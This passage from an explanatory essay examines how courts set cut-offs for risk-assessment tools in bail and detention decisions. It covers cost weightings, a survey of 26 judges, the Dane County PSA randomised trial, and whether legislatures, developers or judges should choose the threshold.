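The rule also gives the weighting implied by a cut-off. A court that detained everyone above a 10% cut-off would be treating a missed offence as nine times as bad as a wrongful detention. At 30%, the Dutch threshold for a high risk of violence, a missed offence counts 2.3 times as much, and at 50% the two mistakes count equally.

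A judge who knows only the rating can compare whole policies. The next table compares them for the 1,000 released Swedish prisoners, counting each wrongful detention as one unit of harm.

| Policy | Wrongly detained | Missed offenders | Total cost if a missed offence counts 3 | Total cost if it counts 9 | Total cost if it counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | 120 | 360 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
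| Detain those rated high | 343 | 29 | 430 | 604 | 923 |
| Detain everyone | 880 | 0 | 880 | 880 | 880 |

Detaining just the people OxRec rated high does the least harm overall only if a missed offence counts between about 4 and 18 times as much as a wrongful detention. Releasing everyone does the least harm below that range, and detaining everyone does the least harm above it, so in either case the rating should not affect the court's decision.

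The rule leaves out several things that would raise the threshold. It assumes that detention always prevents the offence. If detention prevented only half of offences, someone who had set a threshold of 25% should raise it to 40%. The rule also leaves out the harm of detaining someone who would have offended. Wrongful detention may itself lead to crime. APPR's *Pretrial research in 2025 covers broad array of system practices* describes a study in which unnecessary detention before trial increased the odds of a later arrest.

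A judge who can order supervision or treatment instead of jail has a smaller C1, which justifies a lower risk threshold for acting. C2 depends on the offence. Someone who sets C2 with murder in mind, then applies the resulting threshold to a tool that predicts any new arrest, will detain far too many people.

American law favours liberty but does not set a numerical weight for a missed offender. Dane County, Wisconsin, in its plans for pretrial reform, quotes the US Supreme Court as saying that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial is the "carefully limited exception".

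### Where 26 judges drew the line

In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, Monahan and Silver (2003) asked 26 judges how high a person's risk of violence would have to be before they ordered short-term civil commitment for danger to others. The judges chose from five risk classes taken from the MacArthur study, a large American study of violence by people discharged from psychiatric hospitals. As a group they chose the third class, whose members had a 26% chance of committing a violent act. By the cost rule, that makes a missed violent act about 2.8 times as bad as an unnecessary short commitment.

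The judges varied greatly, so one might commit a patient whom another would release. The 26% is also approximate, because the judges had only five options and a judge whose real threshold fell between two classes had to pick one. It should not be applied to prison sentences or to the indefinite commitment of sex offenders, where a wrongful detention lasts much longer. The survey also does not show how these judges would decide about a real patient with a journalist in the courtroom.

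### Why missed offenders are easier to see

When a released person attacks someone, the victim, the press and the judge's critics can all identify the mistake, but nobody, including the detainee, ever finds out that a court has detained someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

In one rare exception, 966 patients were released from maximum-security hospitals or moved to lower security after the US Supreme Court's decision in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). *Risky Business* (2011), an article about the pressures on people who assess risk, cites a follow-up in which only 20% were reconvicted. Some of the patients remained in other institutions, where they had less chance to offend, but the figure still suggests that many had not needed maximum security.

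The article also reports that one forensic hospital fired administrators after a patient escaped, although he harmed nobody while he was out. At another, staff still had low morale and symptoms of distress years after a released patient killed a relative. An assessor who wrongly calls someone dangerous has more protection, because a court or parole board makes the final decision to detain.

*Risky Business* cites a 1995 study by Stevens and Brodsky suggesting that the possibility of a lawsuit leads professionals to recommend more secure placements than the risk data justify. But it acknowledges that little research has measured how wrong predictions affect the people who make them, and that the psychological evidence does not always point towards overprediction. Such pressure plausibly changes some ratings, but the case studies can't show how many.

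The most direct evidence about judges is the University of Alabama thesis, in which fear of false negatives affected rulings in invented cases. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts about their use of risk scores. Esthappan found that judges often deferred to the score when a charge seemed to reflect poverty or addiction more than danger to the public, because a mistake posed little risk to their own reputations. Interviews can reveal a motive that judges would not write in a ruling, but they don't show how often it decides a case. Together the two studies make it likely that fear of missing an offender affects some decisions, but neither measures the size of the effect in real hearings.

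### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran a randomised trial of the PSA at bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court commissioner, whom most of the research calls a judge, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. In a random half of cases, the commissioner saw the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. At one hearing, reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond.

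*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. It counted a signature bond followed by a new crime as a false negative, and cash bail for someone who would not have committed one as a false positive. Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But because the judge received the tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases, the researchers could still measure how it changed the judge's errors. They could calculate only a range for the errors the tool would have made alone, because it never decided a case.

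Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of error. The judge set cash bail in 25% of cases without the recommendation and 26% with it, whereas the tool recommended cash bail in 36%. Following the tool every time would have produced more false positives, with no clear reduction in false negatives.

The researchers then varied how much a false positive counts relative to a false negative, a ratio they call C1/C2. They multiplied the share of false positives by this ratio and added the share of false negatives. The table shows how large the ratio must be before the judge alone is clearly better than the tool alone. The figures for missed court dates and violence come from an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

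| Outcome | Share of people | Judge alone is better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 times as bad as a missed case |
| Any new crime | 25% | 1.78 times as bad |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 times as bad |

Below these ratios, the data do not show which is better. The tool alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The paper says that, for new crime, the judge is preferable when a false positive is about as bad as a false negative or worse. That overstates the result, since a ratio of 1.78 means that a false positive is nearly twice as bad. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad cannot tell from this trial whether to prefer the judge or the tool.

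The result for violence is stronger. The judge did better than the tool even if a missed violent crime is almost three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail, which is close to the ratio implied by Monahan and Silver's survey. Violence was rare, so most of the tool's cash bail recommendations would have been false positives. The comparison with the survey is inexact, though, because a defendant who can pay cash bail goes home.

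Ben-Michael and colleagues used about 40% of the trial's cases and present the results as an illustration of their method. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial and found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, against 58% when the commissioner did not. Yet 28% of people in the PSA group were linked to a new crime, against 27% in the other group, and time in jail did not change either.

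Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, and bail may not have deterred misconduct. They estimate that the bail decision affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, choosing cash bail would seldom have prevented the offences the researchers counted as false negatives, and the cost rule would need a much higher threshold.

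Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object to the trial's design. In the data they examined, a single judge saw the scores in every other case. A judge who wants to treat like cases alike might ignore a score that is available only half the time, so the trial could understate the effect of full adoption. The worry is reasonable, but they support it with a model and simulations rather than observations of judges. The county gave its judicial officers the scores in all assessed cases from January 2020, according to MDRC (2023), but the pandemic shut the county down in March, which would complicate any comparison.

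Studies elsewhere also find small effects. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that a new risk assessment policy in a large Texas county cut pretrial detention by 8.5%, but that the effect disappeared within two months. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research and concludes that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

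### Fewer false positives without more false negatives

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai deny that courts must always accept more false negatives to reduce false positives. They cite Emily Black and others, who argue that developers can almost always find several equally accurate models that make different mistakes, as Singh and Castillo did in Catalonia. A court might therefore find a tool that wrongly flags fewer people without missing more offenders.

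Choosing a different tool can reduce both missed offenders and wrong flags. Lin and colleagues had their own model and the LSI-R each flag half of a group. Their model missed fewer of the people who returned to prison, so it must also have wrongly flagged fewer people.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own test gives their argument less support. Using the COMPAS data, they adjusted a model until it rated similar shares of Black defendants and other defendants high risk. They report that false negatives fell from 90 to 3 while false positives rose from 231 to 421. However, the article may have swapped the two terms. It defines a false positive as a low-risk person rated high, but later describes a rise in false positives as the release of more future criminals. If the labels in the results are reversed, the adjusted model missed 421 offenders, up from 231, and wrongly flagged 3 people, down from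 90.

Their argument gives courts a good reason to look for a better tool before arguing about the cut-off. Once a court has chosen a tool, it still has to decide how many wrongful detentions to accept to avoid one missed offender.

### Who should set the cut-off

The best argument for letting the legislature set the cut-off is that the choice between liberty and safety is a public one. Monahan and Silver describe widespread agreement that setting the cut-off is a matter of policy, not science. Elected representatives can make that choice openly, before any particular case is in the news, and it then applies to everyone. The variation among the 26 judges strengthens this argument, because without a common rule a person's freedom depends partly on which judge hears the case. But a statute can't anticipate every fact, as Virginia's fixed cut-off score showed. Legislators may also fear headlines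 about missed offenders as much as judges do.

Knowing how often a tool is wrong gives its developer no special authority to decide how bad a wrongful detention is. A developer that fixes the cut-off can test the tool there and publish error rates that every user can quote. Those rates are useful, but the developer can publish them without choosing the cut-off. Beaudry and colleagues published OxRec's error rates at several cut-offs, which lets a court or legislature pick one and see the consequences.

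The argument for letting the judge decide is that the harm each kind of error would do differs between defendants. Two days in jail do less harm than five years, and a threat to kill a former partner justifies more caution than a history of bar fights. The judge knows these facts, has to justify the decision and can be overruled on appeal. Scurich makes a related argument for leaving the choice to juries. But judges usually don't disclose the threshold they use, so nobody can check whether it came from the facts or from fear of bad publicity.

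The legislature and the judge could share the decision, with developers supplying the error rates. A statute could set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of hearing, stated as a probability of a specified offence, and let judges depart from it with written reasons. The legislature would then have to say openly how it weighs the two errors, and appeal courts could review the exceptions.

Many places already use a local version of this. In Dane County, the formula that turned PSA scores into recommendations also reflected local policies, values and resources. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* warns local officials that giving the charge much more weight than the risk score may limit the tool's ability to manage risk. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in eight jurisdictions, notes that pretrial officers, like judges, can override a tool's recommendation.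 A legislature that wants its cut-off followed would therefore have to say who may depart from it and require a record of every departure.
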